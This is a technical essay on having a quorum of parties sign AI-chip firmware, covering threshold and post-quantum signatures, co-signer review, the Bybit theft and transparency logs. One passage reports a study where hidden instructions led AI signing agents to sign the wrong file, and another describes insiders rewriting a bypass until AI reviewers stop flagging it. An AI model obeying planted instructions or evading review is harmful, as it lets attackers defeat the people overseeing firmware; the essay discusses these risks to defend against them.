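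Separate signatures make it easier to hold signers responsible. If three parties secretly approved hostile firmware, anyone who obtained the file could see which three had signed it. A threshold signature would show only that enough key shares had been used, so the innocent parties would find it hard to clear their names. The public key also doesn't show how many shares are needed, so buyers could not tell from the chip whether five organizations shared the key or one executive had all of it.

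Even with separate signatures, a party cannot easily prove that it did not sign some other, secret update. Petrie and Aarne think such proof would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the party's private key. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's key in a guarantee processor that puts a serial number or time stamp on everything it signs. A missing serial number would then be a reason to ask what else the state had signed.

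Replacing a signer is easier with a threshold key but less final. The parties can issue new shares that do not work with the old ones, which protects them if a departing member keeps its share. But the old shares still work with each other, so three former members who kept theirs could go on signing firmware for as long as chips trusted that public key. A chip that counts separate signatures can stop accepting a former member's key, but only after it receives an updated list of keys.

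### Which threshold schemes are ready

FROST, the best-known threshold scheme for Schnorr signatures, needs two rounds of messages between the signers. The Internet Research Task Force published a specification for it in 2024, and the FROST team has since submitted it to a larger NIST review.

That review began in January 2026, when *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited researchers to submit designs. Threshold schemes for existing signature types must produce signatures that ordinary verification accepts, so a chip would not need new code to check them.

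By mid-October, NIST had held three rounds of preview talks covering 60 write-ups. The teams still have to submit full specifications and working code, and NIST had not confirmed the deadlines. Public analysis will follow, and NIST may then make recommendations. A chip maker choosing a threshold scheme in 2026 cannot yet rely on the outcome.

FROST is also unlikely to remain suitable for firmware, because a large quantum computer could break the signatures it produces. AI chips may stay in use for years, and their makers are already adding signatures designed to resist quantum computers. A CHIPS Alliance presentation (2025) lists two for Caliptra: ML-DSA, which relies on mathematical structures called lattices, and LMS, which relies only on hash functions.

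ML-DSA signing is much harder to split among several parties than Schnorr signing. The main equations look similar, but ML-DSA's secret must consist of small numbers, and the λ values used to combine the shares can be very large. An ML-DSA signer also discards any result that would leak information about the key and tries again. A group of signers has to decide together whether to discard each result, without revealing the ones they discard.

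*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes the drawbacks of two earlier solutions. One keeps the combining numbers small but works in practice for at most six parties. The other hides large numbers under even larger random noise, which increases the signature to about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the normal size. A chip expecting a standard ML-DSA signature would reject it.

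Mithril, which Celi, Delerue and colleagues (2026) presented to NIST, produces standard signatures for groups of up to six. The parties can create a key jointly or split an existing one. Signing takes less than a second even when the parties are on different continents, and each sends less than a megabyte. The designers have a proof that Mithril is as secure as ML-DSA even if most of the parties are dishonest. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes the underlying work. Mithril could support a 3-of-5 firmware quorum, but its designers have not shown it to be practical for a 5-of-7 quorum. They also warn in their NIST entry that patents may apply.

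A rival scheme shows why a chip maker should wait for such designs to be tested. Kao and Chang (2026) designed *TALUS* to support any number of parties. In July, *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, 2026) showed that someone who only listened to the parties creating a key could work out all the shares of its main secret.

The parties in TALUS broadcast a check value, which is their secret multiplied by a public matrix. Standard ML-DSA hides such a product by adding a small error, but TALUS left the error out, so anyone could recover the secret with ordinary algebra. The same flaw exposed the secret number y during signing, so an eavesdropper could also calculate the main secret from a single signature.

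Niot found another attack that needs a few hundred million signatures. That hardly matters for firmware, because no chip maker issues so many releases. The eavesdropping attack would be far more serious, since it could expose the key before the quorum had signed anything. Niot helped design Mithril and so has an interest in the competition, but other cryptographers can check the algebra. Kao and Chang updated their write-up for NIST in August and claim security only for a limited number of signatures per key.

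Hash-based signatures such as LMS are hard to split among several parties because they have no simple equation to divide. NIST's review includes two hash-based entries, Haystack and TALH, but a chip can avoid the problem by checking that enough parties have each provided a valid signature. Three of Caliptra's LMS signatures take up 4,860 bytes, only slightly more than one ML-DSA-87 signature. Separate signatures are also the more cautious choice for a new chip, because each party would use a method that already has a standard.

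### What the new lattice attacks mean for firmware

In November 2026, Anthropic released results on lattices, including a quantum algorithm for attacking the kind that ML-DSA uses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that the result concerns very large lattices. If designers enlarged each component of ML-DSA's lattice to strengthen it, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed.

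The real ML-DSA keeps its components the same size and uses more of them to increase security. The new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest version, vastly more than attacks that were already impractical. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) therefore advises users of ML-DSA to do nothing for now.

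CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten real systems. It also mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers, which researchers derived from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an old assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. CIRG recommends using the highest security level that an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace.

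The last recommendation is difficult to follow in firmware. A website can change its signature method with a software update, but a chip may have its first public key in fuses and its checking code in read-only memory. Combining schemes from the start is more practical. Caliptra checks an elliptic-curve signature together with either an LMS or an ML-DSA signature, so an attacker has to forge both. OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, pairs an elliptic-curve signature with SLH-DSA, according to its *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*. SLH-DSA is hash-based, so it would survive a complete failure of lattice cryptography.

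Software faults are another reason to combine schemes. Bernstein (2026) argues for keeping an elliptic-curve signature alongside ML-DSA because faults in ML-DSA software could expose far more keys than early quantum computers could break.

A firmware quorum does not remove the need for this, because extra signers give no protection if they all rely on the same broken method, such as the weak hash in AMD's processors.

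### The two signers in Caliptra

Caliptra comes close to a firmware quorum because it requires approval from both the chip's maker and its owner. Its read-only code checks four signatures on each release, two from each party, and refuses the firmware if any of them fails. It also mixes both parties' public keys into its attestation measurements, so a remote regulator could in principle learn whose keys signed the firmware.

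The maker can list up to four elliptic-curve keys, along with up to four ML-DSA keys or 32 LMS keys. The extra keys are spares in case one has to be revoked. Any one key of each type is enough for the maker's approval, so listing more keys doesn't require more people to agree.

Requiring both the maker and the owner to sign firmware protects a cloud company if the maker, or a thief with the maker's key, tries to install harmful firmware on its machines. It does little for a license quorum, because the owner may want to escape the license check and would then be willing to sign. The maker's signature would be the only obstacle, as it is on a chip with a single signer. On chips that Google designs and uses itself, Google could provide both signatures.

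The same hardware might still support a wider quorum if the second public key belonged to a group of outside parties instead of the owner. The group would share the private key through a threshold scheme. The chip would still check two signatures, but the second would require a quorum of the group. The factory would have to fix the group's key permanently so that the owner could not substitute its own.

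### A quorum inside the signing office

Some hardware security modules allow a key to be used only when enough operators present their smart cards. Like the two-person rule described earlier, this stops a thief or a dishonest employee but not the company's leaders, who choose the cardholders.

If the company has a backup of the key, its leaders may be able to load it into another module and issue a new set of cards. A government order addressed to the company would apply to all the cardholders at once. The chip checks only one signature, so the whole office still counts as one signer.

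Thales, which sells hardware security modules, recommends creating Caliptra's LMS keys across several modules in different places. This protects well against a fire or the loss of one site, but it does not require several parties to approve a signature if each module can sign alone with its own part of the key.

An internal quorum becomes more useful if outsiders are given some of the signing cards. For example, a chip maker could give two of five cards to foreign laboratories and require four cards for a signature, so that at least one laboratory would have to take part. This needs no change to the chips, so a maker could introduce it quickly. But the laboratories would have to trust that the maker had no other copy of the key and that its staff had not tampered with the module.

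### Who should sign

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* leaves open who makes the rules, whether the chip's owner alone, a quorum of states, or something in between. Each kind of signer has different strengths and weaknesses.

The chip maker understands the firmware best and has to write every fix, so its signature should probably be required. The chip could require signatures from the maker and any three of five other parties. Petrie and Aarne note that the approval code can include more complex rules than a simple count of signatures, and separate signatures make this easy.

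An owner's signature protects the owner from unwanted updates, but it gives no protection against an owner who wants to remove the license check. It should therefore be in addition to the quorum and never count toward it.

Regulators have legal authority and a reason to preserve the license check. They also answer to a government, possibly the one the quorum is supposed to restrain. Foreign states are more likely to refuse an improper request from that government, but they may also block useful updates as a bargaining tactic. Independent auditors have technical skill and a reputation to protect, though an auditor that depends on the chip maker for most of its income would be a weak safeguard.

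The most obvious signers for an American chip are NVIDIA, a large American cloud company and an American regulator. In a 3-of-5 quorum, those three could approve firmware without the other two signers, and the US government could pressure all three. If no government may have power over more than two signers, at least three of the five must be outside the US government's power.

Counting the people who must sign can be just as misleading. *Governable AI* (2025) proposes that M of N authorized individuals sign the rules for an AI system, and compares this to a majority vote in a parliament. Hundreds of legislators would be hard to bribe, but they all live under the same government, which could pressure them all. Aarne and Petrie similarly expect that a state with several votes would make its representatives vote together.

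Under one proposal, a few major states or blocs would have to approve every update unanimously. Smaller states could form a bloc and share one signature, which would give them a reason to join. The alternative is weighted voting among states, and some multinational companies might also have votes. Major states would probably reject this unless they had enough votes to block an update, because a majority could otherwise write rules that slowed one country's chips.

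Aarne and Petrie also point out that unanimity lets the most risk-tolerant member decide whether a new restriction passes. The most cautious member decides whether an existing one is removed. Unanimity is therefore better for protecting a license check than for adding new safety rules quickly.

The license signers themselves are natural candidates. Earlier, L stood for the coalitions that can approve a license and F for those that can approve firmware, and an attacker with the operator's help needed to control a coalition in L ∪ F. Suppose that new firmware needs the chip maker's signature and also signatures from at least m of the same n parties that sign licenses. Every coalition in F then also belongs to L, so

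L ∪ F = L.

An attacker who captured enough parties to change the firmware could already approve the licenses, so changing the firmware would gain them nothing extra. Adding license signers would again make the whole system safer.

This result assumes that the parties know what they are signing. They can judge a license from the applicant's identity and the amount of work requested, but a firmware file may contain a hidden change that none of them notices. It also assumes that each party guards its firmware key at least as well as its license key.

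Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different updates. A new version of the whole system might need a large majority, while a change to a setting within a fixed range might need fewer signatures. This would save time, but some settings are as important as code. If the number of signatures a license needs were an adjustable setting, a small majority could reduce it from five to one.

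### When an update can change the quorum

Laboratories close, governments leave agreements and people lose keys, so the chip needs a way to accept a new list of signers. An attacker who controlled the quorum once could use the same process to become the only signer.

One defense is to require more signatures for a new list of keys than for ordinary firmware, perhaps four of five instead of three. A thief with three keys could then sign firmware but could not change the list. The five rightful holders would still have their own copies of the stolen keys, so they could approve a new list that leaves out those keys, and then repair any chip whose owner was willing to update it.

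The defense fails if the code that enforces it is in ordinary firmware, because three signers who could not persuade a fourth could approve an update that deletes the four-signature rule. The rule has to be in read-only memory, or in a component whose updates also require four signatures.

Aarne and Petrie consider such "rules about future rules" difficult. Nobody knows how to write code that recognizes, for example, whether a future rule would treat one country unfairly. A numerical limit is much easier to express, such as having the chip permanently refuse any list with fewer than five signers or a threshold below three. Aarne and Petrie warn that the makers may be unable to fix a flaw in a permanent rule, so the rule should be as short and simple as possible.

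The Update Framework, an open-source system for protecting software updates, has a well-developed method for changing signers. It divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys and its own threshold:

- The root role names the keys for all the roles.
- The targets role approves the actual files.
- The snapshot role records which versions of the signed lists belong together.
- The timestamp role regularly confirms which snapshot is the latest.

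The timestamp key is usually on a server connected to the internet, where it is easiest to steal. Stealing it would not let someone approve a harmful file, because that requires the targets keys. The root keys can stay offline, since their holders rarely need them.

Changing the root keys requires signatures on the new list from enough of the old root signers and enough of the new ones. The old signers' signatures show that the change is authorized, and the new signers' signatures prove that they have working keys, which reduces the danger of handing control to a group that cannot sign. Root lists are numbered, and a computer that has missed several must accept them in order.

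An AI chip could use the same procedure for its firmware signers, but the chip would have to run the checks itself. The Update Framework normally runs as software on a computer whose user wants genuine updates. An AI chip's owner may want to avoid them, and could replace any software on the server that contains the chip.

Accepting lists in order also means that old keys remain dangerous. A chip that has been in storage since the first list will still trust the first group of signers. An attacker who collected enough of their keys could make that chip accept a false second list, even if every chip in regular use had moved to the fifth. Former signers would need to destroy their keys or guard them for as long as such chips might exist.

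## What co-signers can check before they sign

Requiring a quorum to sign firmware makes it harder for an attacker to steal or compel enough signatures. It adds little protection if the members approve whatever the chip maker sends them, because an attacker who controls what they see can get genuine signatures from honest members.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The money was in a wallet that required at least three authorized signers to approve each transaction. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the thieves broke into the computer of a developer who worked on Safe{Wallet}, the web application in which Bybit's signers reviewed transactions. The thieves then altered the application so that it worked normally for everyone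 except Bybit. They did not have to steal any of the signers' keys.

When a Bybit signer approved what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, the application sent a different transaction to the signing device. It then restored the original details, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer. The transaction they signed was in effect a software update. It moved no money, but it replaced the code that controlled the wallet with code the thieves controlled. This removed the need for a quorum of signers, so the thieves could then empty the wallet on their own.

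The signing devices gave the signers a chance to notice the altered request. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, one signer said he had not checked the details on his device's screen. Checking might not have helped, because Rivas and colleagues found that both the real and altered requests consisted largely of unreadable data. The most important difference was a 1 where a simple transfer would have had a 0, and Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with a 1 the month before. Thieves had used a similar method to take about $50 million from another company, Radiant Capital, four months before the Bybit theft.

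An attacker deceived all the signers by breaking into the one application they relied on. A co-signer who reads the chip maker's summary of a new release and then approves a hash shown on the chip maker's website also relies on a single source, and could be deceived in the same way.

### Rebuilding the firmware

A co-signer who wanted to know what it was signing would need to do most of the work itself:

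1. The chip maker gives each co-signer the complete source code, the build instructions, the exact versions of the build tools, and the source of the last approved release.
2. Each co-signer compiles the code on its own computers.
3. It compares the result with the maker's binary, bit by bit.
4. It lists every difference between the new source code and the last approved version, and works out whether any of them could affect the license check.
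5. It loads the firmware onto real chips and tries licenses that should fail, such as one with too few signatures or one that the chip has already used.
6. It signs the hash that it computed from its own build.

The comparison in step 3 works only if the same source always produces the same binary. Compilers often record the time of the build or the names of folders, so two builds of the same source can differ in many places, and a hostile change could be among the differences. Engineers can remove this variation by setting the recorded time to a constant value, processing files in a set order and using identical tools. The result is called a reproducible build.

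Reproducible builds let co-signers detect a binary that was altered on the maker's build server, because it will not match the binaries they compile themselves. Co-signers would not detect a malicious change in the source code this way, since they would all compile the same change. A corrupted compiler could also insert the same hidden code into everyone's build, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. Co-signers can reduce this risk by building the compiler from source with tools from a different supplier.

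Step 4 covers more than the code that reads licenses because changes elsewhere in the firmware can also defeat the quorum. Nobody could reread all of the firmware for each release. Matrosov and Pagani (2026) counted 7.1 million lines of C in one laptop's UEFI firmware, more than in a standard build of the Linux kernel, although a tool had reconstructed those lines from the binary. At 500 lines an hour, one person working full time would need about seven years to read them.

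Co-signers would therefore have to focus on the changes in each release. That is reasonable if someone has examined the first version thoroughly, but an insider could spread a bypass over several releases so that each change looks harmless.

Bybit's signers failed at the signature in step 6, and co-signers who let AI agents handle their signing could fail in the same way. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) points out that a device that protects a key cannot distinguish an intended request from one an attacker has inserted. In the paper's design, a person registers the hash of the correct file before the agent starts work, through a channel the agent cannot use, and the system signs only that file. When nobody can know the file in advance, a person has to approve the request.

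Attackers' hidden instructions succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials without these defenses and in none with them. The design also included an AI judge that checked whether each request matched the user's intention, but it approved the wrong file in every trial where that file had a plausible name. A firmware co-signer can avoid relying on such a judge because it can compute the correct hash in advance by rebuilding the firmware itself.

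Co-signers also need to tell one another what they find. Suppose that a chip requires the maker's signature and those of any three of five outside parties, and that each outside party has a 20% chance of noticing a hidden bypass. (The figure is only an illustration, and assumes that they review independently.) If a party that notices the bypass simply declines to sign, the attacker needs only three that miss it. The chance of that is:

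10 × 0.8^3 × 0.2^2 + 5 × 0.8^4 × 0.2 + 0.8^5 ≈ 94%.

A single reviewer whose signature was compulsory would have missed it only 80% of the time. If one party's discovery is enough to warn the others, however, the bypass gets through only when all five miss it:

0.8^5 ≈ 33%.

A rule that protects well against stolen keys can therefore be poor at stopping bad code, unless the co-signers agree to investigate any member's objection before the rest sign.

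### Secret code, private tools and encrypted files

Chip makers usually treat their firmware's source code as a trade secret. A co-signer with only the binary can use software to reconstruct something like the source, but the result lacks the original names and comments and is slow to read. The maker could instead let reviewers read the source in a secure room on its premises. They could study the license check but not take the code away and compile it, so they would have to take the maker's word that the binary came from the code they had read.

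Build tools cause a similar problem. Firmware for the small processors inside a chip may need a compiler that the maker wrote or licensed from another company. If co-signers receive the compiler without its source code, they can repeat the build but cannot examine the compiler itself.

Some makers also encrypt their firmware, and only the chip has the key. Co-signers then cannot compare the file that customers receive with the one they built. Even if a co-signer could encrypt its own build, the result might differ, because many encryption methods add fresh random data each time. A chip designer could solve this by having the co-signers sign the hash of the unencrypted firmware, which the chip would check after decrypting the file. The maker could also sign the encrypted file, so that the chip could reject files from anyone else before decrypting them.

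Access to the source also creates a risk, particularly when some co-signers are foreign governments, because a state laboratory that finds a flaw might keep it for its own use. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the guarantee processor a dedicated block of the chip and publishing only that block's design, so that the maker can keep the rest secret. Reviewers would have far less to read, but they would still need evidence that the secret part could not interfere with the public one.

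### Outside review under OCP S.A.F.E.

Data center operators already depend on firmware from many suppliers, and several operators have hired auditors to examine it. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data center equipment, published a common procedure, the *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (S.A.F.E.), so that operators would not each have to pay for the same audit. The supplier hires one approved reviewer, and many customers can rely on the findings.

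The reviewer begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack the device and how. The reviewer then reads the source code of the firmware and the permanent start-up code, looking for ways around secure boot, keys left in the code and debugging functions that should not be in a finished product. More demanding reviews also cover the boundaries between components, and the most demanding include physical attacks. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes a test in which the security company NCC Group disturbed a device's main chip to get past its firmware checks, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

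The supplier receives a detailed, confidential report and fixes what it can. The reviewer then signs a short report for publication that lists the vulnerabilities and gives a hash of the exact firmware. A co-signer could compare this hash with the hash of its own build. NCC Group (2023) used this procedure to review Caliptra, a design relevant to AI chips, for Microsoft in August and September 2023.

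S.A.F.E. has no passing grade, so a product with known flaws can still have a published report. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a companion standard that gives reviewers specific requirements to check, so that a report can show more than that a review took place.

The supplier also has a lot of influence over the review. It chooses the reviewer, negotiates the scope and decides whether to publish the short report. It can keep a serious finding out of the report while it fixes the problem, typically for up to 90 days. Reviewers have some protection, because the rules exclude firms that the supplier controls, and a reviewer can withhold its report if the supplier has not provided enough information.

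These arrangements suit a supplier and customers who all want a secure product. The co-signers of an AI chip's firmware have to consider that the maker may be hiding something, perhaps under orders, so they would do better to choose the reviewer themselves and read the full report. They should also ask for the firmware to be rebuilt from the reviewed source code, which is not among the steps S.A.F.E. lists. Without a rebuild, the reviewer may have read clean source code while the hash in the report belongs to a binary built from something else.

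### An 18-year-old flaw and the AI models that found it

S.A.F.E. requires a review of every production version. Expert reviews are slow and expensive, but AI models could make them much cheaper. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that the two companies' models had independently found a critical flaw in EDK II, the open-source code on which most hardware makers base their UEFI firmware.

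The fault was in the code that lets a computer boot from a network. The code miscalculated the length of incoming error messages, so an overlong message could overwrite other parts of the firmware's memory. An attacker who could reach the machine during a network boot could run code before the operating system loaded. In Google's laboratory test, a machine started an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on.

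Google's firmware security team found the fault in May, using a system based on its Gemini models that filters and tests possible findings before an engineer sees them. An unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools, and also wrote a repair. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, maintainers had already revised the code four times, and security auditors and automated testing projects had examined it, all without finding the fault. The package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, which may explain part of the delay.

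Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) is good evidence that AI review can find serious firmware faults that experts have missed for years. Co-signers without a large technical staff could benefit most from this kind of review. It could also help them prevent some attacks that need no hostile signer, because a fault like this one lets an attacker bypass the signature check. They would have to review the firmware before its release, because the repair could take months to reach machines already in use, as the paper warns.

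The EDK II finding is much weaker evidence that AI would find a deliberately hidden bypass. The EDK II fault wrote data beyond the memory set aside for it, which is an error in any program, so a reviewer can recognize it without knowing what the program is for. A bypass could avoid all errors of this kind. For example, firmware that gave one particular license number an unlimited work allowance would run normally, and it would be wrong only because licenses are supposed to limit work.

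Programmers call this kind of fault a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The company tested four ways of using language models to look for them, and the simplest worked best. This is encouraging for co-signers. They also have an advantage over someone searching for faults in general, because they can give the model an exact rule, such as "the chip must never work without five valid signatures", and ask it to look for any way to break it.

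But an insider could run the available AI models on a hostile change and keep rewriting it until none of them flagged it. Nobody had designed the 2008 code to deceive a reviewer. Suppose one release in a thousand contains a hidden bypass, and an AI reviewer normally catches 90% of such bypasses. A clean result then lowers the chance of a bypass to about one in 10,000. If the insider has already tested the code against the same model, a clean result leaves the chance at about one in a thousand.

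Co-signers should use several different AI models to review firmware, including some that the chip maker cannot test its firmware against beforehand. They should also not rely on a model made by the company under review. For example, Google designs AI chips and makes Gemini, so a Gemini review of Google's firmware would not be independent.

A few impressive finds also don't show how many faults a model misses. Eclypsium's *Patching the Race Against Time* discusses an important Linux flaw that Anthropic's Mythos model missed, although the hosts thought the model's reasoning might still have pointed a human researcher toward it. Closed source code doesn't necessarily prevent a model from finding faults. The attacks in Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) include one that could remotely put computers running Windows, which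 is closed-source, out of service.

In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, an open-source compression tool found on most Linux systems. He found it almost by chance, after noticing that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. A trusted maintainer had planted the hidden code. Part of it was in the release files but missing from the public source repository, so comparing the two could have exposed it. AI models have improved greatly since then, but fairly testing how well they can find a hidden license bypass would require skilled people to write such bypasses and try to get them past the models.

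### Publishing every release

Review is useless if enough co-signers secretly approve hostile firmware, whether willingly or under coercion. The Bybit thieves tried to leave investigators little evidence. According to Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, the altered code disappeared from Safe{Wallet}'s servers two minutes after the theft, and investigators confirmed the alteration from copies left in a Chrome browser's cache.

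A transparency log is a public, append-only record of released firmware that outsiders can check for unexpected entries. A chip could refuse any firmware that was not in the log. The process would go like this:

1. The maker submits an entry with the firmware's hash, its version number and the chips it is meant for. The log's operator adds the entry to the end of the list.
2. The operator combines the hashes of all the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left. This is the root, and it changes if anyone alters any entry.
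3. Independent organizations called witnesses check that the new log contains all the old entries in the same order. If it does, each witness signs the root.
4. The maker sends out the firmware together with the signed root and an inclusion proof, which consists of the few hashes needed to connect that entry to the root.
5. The chip computes the firmware's hash, uses the proof to calculate the root, and checks that enough witnesses have signed it. If anything fails to match, the chip refuses the firmware.

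In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the maker can prove that C is included by supplying the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The chip combines C's hash with D's, then combines the result with the hash for A and B, which should give the root. A log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes, which is 10 for a thousand releases and 20 for a million. At 48 bytes each, ten hashes take up 480 bytes.

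The witnesses prevent the operator from showing different logs to different people. Suppose a chip requires signatures from seven of ten witnesses. Two conflicting versions of the log would need 14 signatures between them, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both. Honest witnesses never sign conflicting versions, so the operator would need at least four dishonest ones. If a chip requires W signatures from N witnesses, the operator needs at least 2W − N dishonest witnesses.

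This approach goes back to CoSi, a system designed for time servers, website certificates and software updates (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015, *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*). Browsers could already look up certificates in public logs, but the lookup needed a connection that an attacker might control, and it often came after the page had loaded. CoSi attaches the witnesses' approval to the message, so the recipient can check it without contacting anyone.

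CoSi could collect signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds and compress them into one signature of roughly 100 bytes. Its Schnorr signatures, like FROST's, are vulnerable to quantum computers. But an AI chip would not need thousands of witnesses, so it could use separate LMS signatures instead. Seven of the size that Caliptra uses would take up about 11 kilobytes.

Syta and colleagues expect witnesses to make simple checks, such as whether only one binary exists for each version number, but not to recognize every malicious file, so a witness does not vouch for the firmware as a co-signer does. CHAINIAC, which Kirill Nikitin and colleagues presented in 2017, requires more of witnesses. Several developers must approve a release, and independent servers rebuild it from source and confirm that the binary matches before the group signs. CHAINIAC also links releases in a chain, so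 a computer that has been offline can follow it from its last known release to the newest.

Apple and Google already use logs of this kind. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, runs AI requests from customers' devices on Apple's servers. Apple records the servers' software in a public log, and a customer's iPhone sends data only to a server that can prove it is running software from the log. Google keeps a log of official system software for its Pixel phones, and owners and researchers can use the log to check the system software on a phone.

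An AI chip would need a somewhat different system from Google's or Apple's. Google's log helps someone who chooses to check it, but the owner of an AI chip may prefer not to. Apple's system is stricter, because the iPhone withholds its data from an unlisted server. Withholding licenses in the same way would not stop firmware that no longer checks for them, so the chip itself has to refuse to run unlisted firmware. The code that makes it refuse needs the same protection as the code that counts signatures. Otherwise, one hostile release in the log could remove that code, and every later release could be kept secret.

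### A secret update for one data center

Syta and colleagues warned that governments or criminals might coerce or bribe a company into signing a harmful update for particular users. Without a log, three coerced co-signers could approve firmware for a single data center, and the other two might never learn that it existed. If the chips accept only logged firmware, the attackers must either gain control of enough witnesses as well or publish the entry where the other two co-signers can see it. Running a witness takes much less skill than reviewing firmware, so there can be many witnesses, spread over many countries.

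The other co-signers could learn from an entry containing only a hash that a release existed, but not what it did. Witnesses could therefore refuse to sign until the maker had deposited the firmware and its source code with several independent reviewers. An entry for only one customer's chips would deserve particular attention. Attackers could make the entry look ordinary by putting the bypass in a release for all customers, but they would then have to get it past every reviewer.

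A log is still more useful for detection than for prevention. Witnesses may sign within seconds, and a data center could install the firmware minutes later, before anyone has read it. As with attestation, the threat of exposure may not deter a group that is about to take control of the government.

Designers could give reviewers more time by requiring the chip to check for two roots that both include the release, with witnesses' dates at least 14 days apart. The chip could compare those dates without a clock of its own. The wait would give the other co-signers a chance to warn others before any chip ran the firmware, but it would also delay urgent repairs for just as long.

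Chips that stay offline get only part of the benefit. They can check the inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures, which arrive with the firmware. But the log entry proves only that somebody published the release, and offline chips that already accept it get no warning if reviewers later find a bypass in it. Offline chips also send no attestation reports, so outsiders who spot a suspicious log entry cannot tell which chips are running that firmware.

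## Urgent patches, vetoes and lockouts

A chip maker that signs firmware alone can release a repair as soon as its engineers finish it. Under a firmware quorum, the maker must also wait for co-signers, who may be traveling, still reading the code or unwilling to sign. Every chip keeps the flaw until enough of them sign, even if the flaw lets owners bypass the license check that the quorum is meant to protect.

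Suppose that the co-signers have already reviewed a fix, and that a request to sign reaches each of them within a day with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 quorum, the chance that enough of them can sign that day is:

10 × 0.9^3 × 0.1^2 + 5 × 0.9^4 × 0.1 + 0.9^5 ≈ 99.1%.

| Firmware quorum | Chance of enough signers within a day | Refusals that block an update |
|---|---|---|
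| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 2 |
| 5 of 7 | 97.4% | 3 |
| 7 of 7 | 47.8% | 1 |

If each signer is available 90% of the time, a 3-of-5 or 5-of-7 quorum is more dependable than a single signer. Even a 7-of-7 quorum is usually complete within days. If each missing signer has a 90% chance of responding on each later day, all seven will have signed within two days 93% of the time and within three days 99% of the time. Firmware repairs often take months to reach machines after their release, so a delay of a few days matters little. Rebuilding and reviewing the code would probably take the co-signers longer than signing it.

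These figures assume that signers are absent for unrelated reasons. If there is also a 2% chance that a war or a large cyberattack cuts off three of the five signers at once, the chance of missing the one-day deadline rises from 0.9% to 2.8%. An attacker who is already exploiting a flaw could cause such an absence on purpose without having anyone's key.

### When the keyholders could not travel

The internet's domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, depends on a master key that no one person can use alone. According to RIPE NCC (2020), the key is in a hardware security module that works only when three of seven smart cards are present, each belonging to a different member of the internet community. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, normally brings cardholders together four times a year to produce three months of signatures each time.

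The first ceremony of 2020 took place four days late. The organizers had to consider whether they could finish before the cardholders flew home (ICANN, 2020). Then the pandemic stopped most international travel. ICANN had chosen cardholders from around the world to reduce risk, but their distance from the facility now kept them all away at once.

ICANN considered having the cardholders send in their credentials, or drilling open the safe deposit boxes that held the credentials. Myasoedov (2020), replying on a mailing list, warned that using the credentials without their owners present would "shatter confidence" in the system. ICANN chose the first option. Four cardholders sent the keys to their boxes to staff, who stood in for them at the ceremony in California, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020).

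The emergency plan put a complete quorum inside ICANN. Three cards were enough, and although different employees looked after the different credentials, they all worked for ICANN. Outsiders had some protection because ICANN streamed the ceremony online and the absent cardholders followed it remotely. The staff also signed enough material for three quarters instead of one, so they could avoid another ceremony that year (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 41*, 2020).

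A quorum can also lose a signer permanently. The International Association for Cryptologic Research needed key shares from all three of its trustees to count the votes in its 2025 election. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reported that one trustee lost a key and the association had to cancel the result. The association decided to hold the election again with a 2-of-3 rule. Under the new rule, votes can still be counted if one key is lost, but two trustees can collude, which the old rule was supposed to prevent.

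Lost keys could also lock out firmware signers over the years that a chip stays in use. Suppose each of seven signers has a 1% chance per year of losing its key, and nobody replaces lost keys. After five years, a 7-of-7 quorum has a 30% chance of being permanently unable to sign (1 − 0.99^35). For a 5-of-7 quorum, the chance is about 0.4%.

### How many refusals block an update

An absent signer usually comes back, but one who refuses can hold out indefinitely. As with licenses, blocking an update under a k-of-r quorum takes r − k + 1 refusals, which leave only k − 1 signers to approve it. Aarne and Petrie write that a major state would need at least n − k votes, out of n in total, to block new rules by itself, but that is one vote too few. Under a 5-of-7 rule, five signers can still approve an update if two refuse, so blocking it takes three refusals.

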